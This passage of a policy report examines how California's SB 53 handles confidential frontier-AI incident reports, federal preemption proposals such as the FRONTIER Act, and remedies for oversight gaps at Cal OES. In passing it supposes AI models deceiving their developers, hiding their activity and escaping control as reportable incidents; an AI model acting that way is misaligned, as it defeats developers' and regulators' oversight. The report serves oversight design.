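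A secure platform would protect the reports on their way to another state, but not necessarily after they arrived. New York exempts shared reports only from its own public records law. If DIGIT sent a summary to a state without a similar AI law, a journalist there could request it, and the agency that received it would need an exemption in that state's law to withhold it. DIGIT could avoid most of this risk by sending only the company's name and the filing date, which Cal OES could use to check whether it had left its own copy unopened.

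## Who would oversee the reports if federal law took over?

A bill in the US House would have AI companies send their safety reports to the Department of Commerce instead of the states. California's auditor and legislators have no authority over that department, so federal watchdogs would have to check whether anyone there read the reports. SB 53 also lets Cal OES hand over part of its job without waiting for Congress.

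### The federal substitution rule in SB 53

Cal OES may designate by regulation a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to SB 53's incident reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard does not have to require developers to report to California. A developer that declares to Cal OES that it will use the federal standard can comply with SB 53's incident reporting rules by meeting that standard.

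Companies can normally ignore federal guidance, but if Cal OES designated it, it could become binding on companies that declared they would follow it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, works with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic on a voluntary basis. Suppose CAISI asked developers to report serious incidents to it within ten days, and Cal OES designated that request. A company that had declared it would follow the request would violate California law if it missed the deadline. California's Attorney General could then seek a penalty from a large developer, but would first have to find out that the report was missing, and only CAISI would have been expecting it.

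It is unclear whether Cal OES has designated any federal standard. Congress has not passed a law on reporting frontier AI incidents, so for now Cal OES could only designate a federal regulation or guidance document. The public could find out about a designation fairly easily, since California agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments for at least 45 days and get approval from the state's Office of Administrative Law. Anyone with an interest in the regulation can also ask a court to declare it invalid.

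The public process is useful because Cal OES would be deciding whether to give up its own clearest duty, the review of incident reports. It could have good reasons to do so, since companies would avoid duplicate filings and a two-person team would have less to read. But auditors, legislators and judges would also have less to examine. In the earlier example of three companies with one incident each, if two had switched to a federal standard, Cal OES's annual report would cover one incident instead of three, because it includes only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed.

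Cal OES also doesn't have to consider how well the federal agency does its job. A federal rule requiring reports within 72 hours could qualify even if the agency never read them. Cal OES must revoke a designation if the federal standard no longer meets the act's conditions, but none of those conditions requires federal officials to read the reports.

The substitution rule does not cover summaries of risks from internal use. It excuses developers from the incident reporting section, but the duty to send summaries is in a different section. A company could therefore report an incident to the federal government and still have to send Cal OES a quarterly summary of the risks behind it. No law would require the two governments to compare the report with the summary.

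A federal contract can also override SB 53. Under Section 5, the act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If the Defense Department hired a company on the condition that it tell nobody else about incidents in its work, the company could argue that it owed California no report, and Cal OES might never learn that the contract existed.

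### Attempts to override state AI laws

Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them through Congress. But on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Newsom signed SB 53 about three months later.

President Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order had the Justice Department set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national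 standard".

The administration has also opposed state bills that were still under consideration. In February 2026, a White House office told a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. The bill would have required incident reports to be sent to a state AI office within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Political pressure can therefore keep a state from creating a reporting system even if the president cannot abolish one.

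Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years and made CAISI responsible for overseeing large frontier developers, with $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) suggests the draft could override all three state frontier laws. On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the part that would override state laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 98 of them were Republicans.

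Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It would override state rules only on transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. That narrower scope won the support of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, according to the Office of Lori Trahan. But SB 53 mainly covers those subjects, and the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names it, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption clause is aimed at. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, objected that the clause would take effect immediately and never expire. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after the House referred it to committees the day it was introduced.

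The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws that are more protective. Politico reported that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, and no newer text appears to have come out by 2 December.

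If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends in early January, members will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses but will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. A new federal law is possible in 2027, but companies will probably keep reporting to California for at least part of that year.

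### Why an executive order can't cancel SB 53

The US Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order mainly directs federal employees, and it can override a state law only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), for example, the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas courts set aside the state's procedural rules, even to carry out an international court's decision.

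Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler campaigns against preemption, but his position is the usual legal view. Trump's order is consistent with it, because he would not need a task force to challenge state laws in court if he could cancel them by order.

Federal agencies can sometimes override state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comment on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, but it does not bind judges. The FTC's argument would also be hard to apply to SB 53's incident reports, because Congress has not created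 a federal reporting system that they could conflict with.

Funding conditions could be more effective, since a state might repeal a law to keep its broadband money. But the president generally cannot add conditions to federal grants without Congress's authorization, and Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the order's conditions.

### Lawsuits against state AI laws

Nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53 or the related laws in New York and Illinois. The Justice Department first intervened against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, when it moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The department claimed that Colorado's law, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms, violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by compelling some kinds of discrimination and allowing others (Cooper,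 Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). SB 53 has no rules on discrimination, so this argument would not help a company challenge it. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled.

xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law is a closer comparison. Besides its complaint about trade secrets, the company argues that the state is forcing it to speak, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. A federal judge refused to block that law temporarily, The American Bazaar reported. In Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that an appeals court could still use the case to undermine AI disclosure laws generally.

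SB 53's public documents would be more vulnerable to such a ruling than its confidential reports, because a company that reports privately to an agency does not have to tell the public anything. But the Supreme Court has struck down a confidential reporting rule before. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), it rejected a California requirement that charities give the Attorney General the names of their major donors in confidence. The trial court had found that the Attorney General's office accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential donor forms online. AI companies would have a weaker argument because that case was about freedom of association, but a leak from Cal OES would still help a company challenge SB 53.

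If a court struck down SB 53's reporting rules, companies would stop sending reports to Cal OES, and no federal agency would automatically receive them instead. A law from Congress could at least provide a replacement.

### What would the FRONTIER Act do with the reports?

Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 bill in the US House of Representatives, companies would report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The secretary of commerce would choose this official without the Senate confirmation that most federal under secretaries need, so senators would lose a chance to question the person responsible for the reports. The bill does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although the under secretary could presumably use its staff.

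Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Unauthorized access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would each count, even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would therefore have been much more likely to require a report, although OpenAI could still have disputed that it lost control.

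Large developers would also send a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule that the under secretary accepted. The bill would require the under secretary to "review each report" submitted under the subsection that covers both incident reports and these summaries. A summary probably counts as a "report", though a lawyer could argue otherwise, because the subsection uses the same word in its secrecy rule and Congress is unlikely to want the summaries left unprotected. None of the three states has expressly required anyone to read the summaries. Like SB 53, the bill does not define a review or set a deadline for one.

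Commerce would receive some documents that California does not. If a company published a safety document with redactions, it would have to send the under secretary the full version. Under SB 53, the company has to keep the full version for five years but does not have to send it to the state. Federal staff could check whether a redaction was justified, but they would also have more secrets to protect.

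State attorneys general could choose to receive copies of the incident reports and internal-use summaries. California's Attorney General has no automatic right to either now, so a federal law that ended reporting to Cal OES could give the Attorney General more information than SB 53 does. But states would opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write, and the bill sets no deadline for writing them. An under secretary who did not want states to see the reports could delay the regulations, and states might have to sue for access.

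Companies could face larger penalties under the federal law than in California. The maximum would be $1 million per violation, but each day would count as a separate violation, so the penalty for a report that was 20 days late could reach $20 million. Under SB 53, the maximum for the same late report would be $1 million if a court counted it as one violation. The federal penalties would also apply to frontier developers of any size, and a court could order a company to comply.

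The bill could leave a gap in incident reporting of up to six months, because it would override state reporting rules as soon as it became law but give the under secretary 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, companies could stop reporting incidents to California that day, and Commerce might not be ready until 28 August. In the meantime, companies would still have to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a model that deceived its developer without putting anyone in immediate danger might go unreported.

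### Four possible outcomes

In all four outcomes below, Cal OES would keep the reports it already has. No state or federal proposal appears to require it to send them to the federal government. SB 53 lets Cal OES share old incident reports with the federal government but does not expressly let it share the summaries.

The row for a federal ceiling is based on the July bill. The row for a federal floor is less certain because it relies on the outline of Trahan's new version.

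| Outcome | Who receives new reports | What California's watchdogs could reach | What federal watchdogs could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Cal OES | All of Cal OES's files | Only reports that a federal agency receives from Cal OES or a company |
| Federal floor: states may be stricter | Commerce, and Cal OES where California's rules are more protective | Cal OES's old files and any new ones; perhaps the Attorney General's copies of federal reports | Commerce's files |
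| Federal ceiling: states may not add their own rules | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Cal OES's old files; perhaps the Attorney General's copies of new reports | All new reports |
| Federal substitution rule | A federal agency receives incident reports from companies that choose the federal standard; Cal OES receives the other incident reports and all summaries | Everything still at Cal OES | Incident reports sent to the federal agency |

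If Congress does nothing, Cal OES will continue to receive reports, and California's watchdogs will keep the powers they have now. Federal auditors will normally have no reason to examine the program.

A federal law that sets only a minimum standard, or floor, might still override parts of SB 53. Under Trahan's outline, the federal law would preempt only state laws that are less protective. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, and its definition of an incident is narrower. A company could therefore argue that the federal rules had replaced California's incident reporting, leaving Cal OES with nothing new to review.

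California could reply that reporting to two agencies protects people better than reporting to one. This argument would probably fail if the law required a judge to compare the two systems rule by rule, because the federal deadline is shorter. If the judge could consider the whole system, having a state agency also read the reports might help California's case. Newsom's proposed 48-hour deadline would greatly strengthen the state's argument.

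If SB 53 survived, Cal OES and Commerce would both have many of the same incident reports. They could exchange lists to find reports that one of them had missed, but the State Auditor could examine only Cal OES's part in the exchange.

The July bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas it covers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new" because they already exist. The sponsors clearly intended to override SB 53, but judges give more weight to a law's text than to its sponsors' summary, so the word "new" could lead to a lawsuit.

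Even if California lost, Cal OES would still have to protect the old reports and finish reviewing any incident reports among them, because the bill would block only obligations on developers and SB 53 applies only "to the extent" that federal law does not preempt it. The State Auditor could check whether Cal OES had done this work. But legislators would have little reason to keep paying two people to manage a collection that no longer grew. The reports could go unread until the agency was allowed to destroy them, and SB 53 does not set a minimum time for keeping them.

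It is less clear whether the Attorney General could still penalize a company for SB 53 violations committed before the federal law took effect. The bill would prohibit states from enforcing the preempted rules and makes no exception for earlier violations. A company that hid an incident in 2026 might escape a state penalty if the bill became law before anyone found out.

California's protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive, because the bill would override state rules on what developers disclose, not on what their employees do. So an employee could still warn the state Attorney General that a company had hidden an incident from Commerce. The June draft included federal whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not include them.

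Under the federal substitution rule, if Cal OES designated a federal standard, each company could decide whether to use it. For example, three of six large developers might send their incident reports to the federal government while the other three continued to report to Cal OES. An auditor would need a list of the companies that had switched to tell whether a missing report was a problem. Cal OES should have that list, because companies must declare their choice to it. The auditor would also need the date of each switch, because a company could switch back.

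The substitution rule could also apply if federal law set only a floor. The July bill's incident rules look stricter than SB 53's, so if Congress passed similar rules as a floor, Cal OES could designate them as a substitute. Companies could then follow the federal rules instead of reporting to California, even though Congress had let the state keep its own reporting system.

### Who would watch the Commerce Department?

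The Commerce Department has its own inspector general, who could ask to see every report and the log of who had opened it. Like SB 53, the bill limits access to people with "a specific need to know", but this would not stop the inspector general because the bill does not mention inspectors general. The inspector general could also begin an audit without a legislative committee's approval, which California's State Auditor usually needs. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, as happened in 2025.

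The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has more protection. The president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general, who serves a 15-year term. GAO has a legal right to agencies' records and can sue an agency that refuses to provide them, although the White House can block some of these lawsuits. It usually starts an investigation because a congressional committee requested one or a law requires one.

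The July bill would require GAO to report every year on the private organizations that assess AI companies, including how many there were and whether they were independent of the industry. These reports would help Congress check the assessors, but the bill would not require GAO to find out whether Commerce had read the assessors' work, which is the oversight needed here. A committee could ask GAO to do that separately.

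Congress would receive an annual report on critical safety incidents, starting by 1 January 2028. The report would leave out companies' names and combine information about different incidents, so it would have many of the same weaknesses as California's report. But congressional committees can subpoena a report and vote to discuss it in a closed hearing, which California's committees mostly cannot do.

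Congress appears able to get sensitive records from Commerce. On 19 November, Representative Brian Mast, a Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records of the department's decisions on selling AI chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, the records showed that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May. Mast belongs to the president's party, so party loyalty does not always prevent oversight. Democrats will have a stronger incentive to investigate the administration when they take over the committees in January.

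The bill's emergency powers would let the secretary of commerce order a company to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to send the order to four congressional committees within three days, but the bill would not require any notice to Congress if the secretary received a warning and decided not to issue an order.

State attorneys general might also learn about an ignored warning from independent assessors' reports. The largest developers would have to hire an independent organization, licensed by Commerce, to assess their safety. If the organization concluded that its earlier findings were no longer valid, it would have to send Commerce a new report within seven days, and states could opt in to receive these reports. It is unclear whether they would get full copies, because one part of the bill gives participating states the reports, another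 provides redacted copies, and only federal officials have an express right to see the unredacted versions on request.

Members of the public could request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release them unless an exemption applies. The bill would exempt the independent organizations' assessments from the Act but does not mention incident reports or internal-use summaries. Commerce could probably still withhold most of their contents as confidential business information. If a requester sued, the judge could make Commerce list the documents it was withholding and justify withholding each one. A journalist who sued might learn that the department had 12 incident reports but not be allowed to read any of them.

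### The case for one federal recipient

One agency that received every report could notice patterns that separate state agencies might miss. If models at two companies used the same method to hide their activity, someone who read both reports could warn the rest of the industry. Commerce could also compare the reports with CAISI's evaluations and classified intelligence, which state officials usually cannot see.

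This argument appeals even to some opponents of broad preemption. Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House helped defeat, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He wants states to keep control of subjects such as fraud and children's safety online.

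The federal government could also afford more expertise. The June draft's $300 million for CAISI is $100 million a year, about 160 times the $618,000 the governor proposed for Cal OES's program. CAISI would have had many other responsibilities, but even a small share could pay for specialists in biological weapons and cybersecurity. The July bill does not authorize a similar amount. It would charge companies fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

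Industry groups also argue that a single standard would be cheaper. At the 1 December panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. This is a weak reason to end reporting under SB 53, which applies only to companies that train extremely large models. The association has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate covers state AI laws of every kind and depends on the association's own assumptions, so it is almost no help in judging the cost of sending the same incident report to two agencies.

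The strongest argument for federal law taking over is that, if every official did their job, an unread report would probably come to light sooner in Washington than in Sacramento. The July bill would require someone to read the internal-use summaries, and Commerce already has an inspector general who could check that this happened. California has not required anyone at Cal OES to read the summaries, nor has it given the agency an inspector general.

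### The case for keeping state recipients

Opponents worry that federal officials might not do their jobs. The secretary of commerce, the under secretary and the US attorney general would all work for the president, who could also dismiss the inspector general. An administration that wanted to protect an AI company could ignore the company's reports, decline to sue it and replace an inspector general who questioned those decisions. The president cannot dismiss state officials, who receive their own reports from AI companies under the current system.

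A dispute over chip exports shows that this worry has a practical basis. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating a major Nvidia customer, Megaspeed, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department. This sequence of events does not prove that Nvidia influenced the decision, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings linked to the commerce secretary's family affected his decisions. They have not shown that the holdings did, but the same secretary could choose the official who reads AI companies' reports.

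The Office of Lori Trahan (2026) argued in June that states could prevent this kind of failure. Under the June draft, state attorneys general could receive the companies' nonpublic information and enforce the federal rules, so the office said the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". This is a good answer to the claim that a federal ceiling would leave states with no role. A state attorney general who received a worrying report could ask Commerce about it and sue the company for breaking the federal law.

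But the July bill would let the US attorney general take control of a case. Suppose California sued a company in May 2027 for hiding an incident, and the US attorney general sued over the same violation in June. California's case would have to stop. If the federal government then settled for a small penalty and the settlement was binding, California could not resume its case. The company might prefer such a settlement to facing California in court.

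Sharing reports widely would also make them harder to protect. If 20 states opted in, 21 offices would have copies. If each office had the 2 percent yearly chance of a serious breach used in the earlier example, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 35 percent. Commerce could reduce the risk by having states read the reports on a secure federal system, but it could then cut off their access.

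Political rivalry may provide a better check on Commerce than on Cal OES for the next two years. Democrats will control Congress and won additional attorney general offices in November, and they will be looking for mistakes by a Republican administration. In California, one party runs the Legislature, the Attorney General's office and the agency that receives the reports. A later election could end this advantage by giving one party both Congress and the White House. If separate state agencies received the reports, a single national election would be less likely to weaken oversight of them all at once.

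## How could the gaps be closed, and at what cost?

Oversight of Cal OES would have to catch several failures. Staff could leave reports unread, or go easy on a company they hope to work for. Someone could leak a report, or use it to trade shares before its contents became public. The agency could also exaggerate a danger to win a bigger budget or justify shutting down a model, and people who couldn't read the reports would struggle to contradict it.

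The bills planned for the legislative session that opens on 7 December 2026 don't appear to address these failures. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on his administration's recommendations (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He didn't name them, but Wolffe mentions Josh Becker's proposal to pace AI development and Jerry McNerney's to set safety standards and require evaluations. Both proposals are aimed at companies, as were all four topics in the order that requested the recommendations (State of California, 2026, *Executive Order N-9-26*). None of the six remedies below has a known sponsor, although the full drafts might include one of these remedies.

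### Publishing the numbers

The cheapest remedy is to make Cal OES publish how many reports it received, how many its staff read, how long that took and what they did next. The Legislature could amend section 22757.13(g) of SB 53, which sets out the annual report, to require these figures and to include the internal-use risk summaries that the report now omits.

California has considered similar rules for investigators of workplace deaths. A version of Assembly Bill 2321 pending in August would have required a bureau within Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, to record its reasons whenever it declined to investigate or refer a case. The bureau would also have had to report its staff vacancies to the Legislature, according to National Law Review's *California’s Updated AB 2321 Awaits Vote in State Senate* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law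 Review's *Understanding California AB 2321, Part 1*, but it is unclear whether the final text kept these provisions. Both requirements would suit Cal OES. An official who decided not to warn anyone about an incident would have to write down why, and an auditor could read the explanation later.

Published numbers would expose a backlog and make some exaggeration harder. For example, a director would have trouble claiming that there were many incidents if the annual total was two. But Cal OES would be counting its own work, and it could count a report as read after an employee had only skimmed it. Readers would also learn almost nothing from the numbers about favoritism or leaks.

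Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could become "bureaucratic sludge" unless Cal OES analyzes and shares the information in them. The foundation generally opposes regulation, but people who want stricter AI laws have just as much reason to worry about this. Counting the follow-up questions Cal OES asks would be a rough test of whether it analyzes the summaries. If it received 24 in a year and asked the companies nothing, either the summaries were unusually clear or nobody was examining them closely.

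### A regular audit

The Legislature could require the State Auditor to review Cal OES's handling of AI reports every two years. This would add about one sentence to SB 53, and no committee would have to approve each audit. A second sentence could confirm that auditors have a "specific need to know" the contents of the internal-use reports, which would prevent a lawsuit over access.

Besides finding unread reports, auditors could look for favoritism by comparing how staff treated different companies. If staff contacted one company about a late summary after a week but gave another three months, they would have to explain the difference. Auditors could also compare the access log with the financial disclosures that many state officials must file each year. They would probably miss a favor that an official promised over the phone, and would arrive too late to stop most leaks.

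At the earlier estimate of $300,000 per audit, an audit every two years would cost an average of $150,000 a year. That is about a quarter of the $618,000 proposed for running the program, which would be an unreasonably high overhead for most government work. If the first audit found no serious problems, later ones could be limited to a 400-hour check of the logs and a sample of files, which would cost about $80,000.

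### Lessons from bank examinations

Bank regulators have long had to reconcile secrecy with oversight. Examiners write confidential reports on banks' weaknesses, and publishing one could cause a run on the bank. Federal law still requires an outside review when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million. The inspector general of the agency that supervised the bank must find out why the loss occurred, and can read the examiners' files to do so.

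The Federal Reserve and California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation jointly supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and complexity. The Federal Reserve's own review counted 31 unresolved warnings at the bank, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had recorded many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. The California agency reached a similar conclusion about its own work.

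Cal OES could also read a warning and do too little about it, and a log of opened files would not reveal that. The Legislature could copy the federal rule by requiring an audit within six months of any AI incident that kills or injures someone. This would cost nothing in years without such an incident, but the audit would come only after the harm.

Outside reviews have been less effective at catching favoritism. In one case, the public learned of alleged favoritism from an employee rather than an auditor. Carmen Segarra, an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, secretly recorded meetings before her dismissal in 2012. The parts that journalists published in 2014 suggested that her colleagues were too deferential to Goldman Sachs, but the New York Fed rejected her account.

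Bank files have also leaked. In 2014, a Goldman Sachs employee who had previously worked at the New York Fed got confidential documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told Congress that hackers had read emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances.

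### An inspector general

An inspector general could examine the AI files every month and question staff while they still remembered what they had done. This is probably the best remedy for favoritism and misuse, because both depend on people's motives, which an investigator can look into by taking complaints and interviewing witnesses. Without expert help, an inspector general might still miss a badly reasoned risk assessment.

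The Legislature would have to pass a new law to create the office and give it access to records, its own budget and protection against dismissal. The administration's budget request for SB 53 works out to roughly $300,000 per position. At that rate, a four-person office for the AI files alone would cost about $1.2 million a year, twice as much as the program it would check.

It would make more sense to create an inspector general for all of Cal OES. The agency's $3 billion budget and abandoned 911 system design would provide plenty to investigate. An eight-person office would cost about $2.4 million, or less than 0.1 percent of the agency's budget. It would spend most of its time on grants and disaster money, so the law should also require it to check the AI files every year.

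A different approach would take AI regulation out of the governor's office. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure that would create a California AI Safety Commission, an independent state body with authority over frontier AI companies. The measure doesn't appear to have become law.

An independent commission would need oversight too, as the California Public Utilities Commission shows. The governor appoints its members but cannot dismiss them, and much of what utilities tell it is confidential by law. In 2010, a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas & Electric exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. Federal investigators found that the commission had failed to detect weaknesses in the company's pipeline safety program.

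San Bruno later sued the commission for its records. Emails released in 2014 showed the company lobbying the commission for its preferred judge in a gas rate case, and the company dismissed three executives. In 2016, the State Auditor examined the commission's rules on private contacts. A similar lawsuit could expose favoritism at Cal OES, because SB 53 exempts companies' reports from disclosure but not officials' ordinary correspondence.

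### Letting legislators read more

The Legislature could turn Cal OES's option to share incident reports into a duty by amending section 22757.13(e) of SB 53. The agency would then have to brief the speaker of the Assembly, the president pro tem of the Senate and the Republican leader in each house within, say, ten days of receiving a report. Four legislators would not normally make up a committee quorum, so the constitution's rules on open committee meetings probably would not apply.

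Briefing the leaders of both parties would be the quickest way to catch an ignored warning. It would also discourage exaggeration, because they would hear the evidence for the director's claims. But the person giving the briefing would choose what to mention, and couldn't describe a report they hadn't opened.

Legislators could check what they were told if they had access to the documents. To include the internal-use summaries, they would need to pass a bill that adds the summaries to the list of reports Cal OES may send and states that certain legislators and staff have a need to know their contents. The bill could also set a penalty for leaking a summary. If six companies each filed four 30-page summaries a year, there would be 720 pages, which most legislators would not read. Hiring one technically trained employee, at about $300,000 a year, would make access much more useful.

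A US Senate investigation of fusion centers, the police-run intelligence centers that California's State Auditor is now examining, shows what overseers can learn by reading the underlying files. Federal rules restrict the personal information that the centers may keep in their criminal intelligence databases, but those rules do little to show whether the centers' work is any good. In 2012, investigators for a Senate subcommittee read 610 draft intelligence reports that federal officials had written at the centers over 13 months. Officials never published 188, often because they contained nothing useful or might have violated civil liberties rules. They published many others months late.

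The investigators also asked for an internal assessment that had found widespread weaknesses at the centers. The Department of Homeland Security at first denied that the assessment existed, then questioned whether it could share it with Congress, and finally handed it over. The investigators also checked several of the department's success stories and concluded that it had overstated the centers' contributions. The department called the Senate report outdated and inaccurate. But a committee that relied on briefings would probably have heard the success stories and not learned of the assessment.

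Fusion center files later leaked through a contractor, not the Senate. In 2020, hackers took about 270 gigabytes of police files from a Texas company that ran websites for fusion centers and other agencies. The files included material from a center in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### An outside expert panel

A small panel of AI specialists could read a sample of summaries and judge whether Cal OES staff had understood them. Ordinary audits are weak at this. The panel would also be well placed to notice if the agency had exaggerated a risk, but it wouldn't be good at detecting leaks or insider trading. Five experts who each worked 12 days a year at $1,000 a day would cost $60,000 a year.

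The governor can convene experts without new legislation. One such group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its eight principles include independent checks on companies' safety claims, but no check on the agency that receives those claims. A panel would need clear legal authority to read confidential reports, since a volunteer might not count as "personnel" under SB 53.

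The act already contains a model for appointments. It requires a 14-member consortium for CalCompute, a planned public computing center, and has the speaker choose three members and the Senate Rules Committee choose three. A panel for the AI reports could be smaller, but the Legislature should choose at least some of its members, because if the governor appointed them all, the panel would be reviewing the office that appointed it.

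Independence would be hard to achieve in such a small field. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 report, now works at Anthropic, according to the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues. The Carnegie report's advisers included Mark Ghilarducci, a former director of Cal OES. Gillian Hadfield, who reviewed a draft of the 2025 report, was also on the panel that advised Newsom this autumn, according to CalMatters.

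A panel could start with California's new conflict-of-interest rules for AI auditors, and should apply them to ties with Cal OES as well. The rules bar auditors whose financial or employment interests could impair their objectivity, and those who would be evaluating their own work. An audit firm also can't assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The rule on financial interests should cover people who still own shares in a former employer, for whom 12 months may be too short.

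### Would more readers mean more leaks?

In the bank and fusion center cases above, the leaks came from an agency employee, an agency's email system and a contractor's website, not from an auditor or a legislator. A few well-known cases can't show how often each kind of leak occurs, but they suggest that limiting oversight would not remove the main risks.

Legislators and their staff sometimes leak. Senator Patrick Leahy left the Senate Intelligence Committee in 1987 after letting a reporter see a draft report, and in 2018 the committee's former security director pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters. Politicians also have more reason than auditors to talk to journalists.

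Auditors, legislators and experts could read the summaries without receiving copies. They could do so in a locked room at Cal OES, leaving their phones outside and taking notes only on what the agency had done. They could still repeat what they read, but hackers would have no second collection to steal. Reviewing the access controls could also make the original collection safer.

### Would companies write less?

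A company's lawyers may remove useful details if they expect hostile readers. SB 53 punishes false statements but not vague ones, so a company could respond to more oversight by writing that it had "identified and managed several risks".

Aviation offers some evidence that people report more candidly to readers who cannot punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration began a confidential reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could penalize them. NASA took over the reports in 1976 and removes names before sharing them. It has since received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who wrote one. A State Auditor who examines Cal OES is more like NASA than the FAA, because the Auditor cannot penalize an AI company. A legislator can embarrass a company or write a bill against it, so legislative access is more likely to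 make companies cautious. The comparison is imperfect because pilots report voluntarily, while AI companies are required to report.

Banks' reports on suspicious transactions are also mandatory. In 2020, journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 of these secret reports, many of which a US Treasury employee had leaked. Banks filed more than two million reports in 2019 and about 4.6 million in the government's 2023 fiscal year, so the leak did not stop banks from filing. But banks risk penalties for filing too few, and the totals don't show whether the reports became vaguer.

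Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded to the hack of the bank regulator by sending it less information electronically. Poor security at Cal OES could therefore reduce AI developers' candor more than a careful audit would.

### Partisanship and expense

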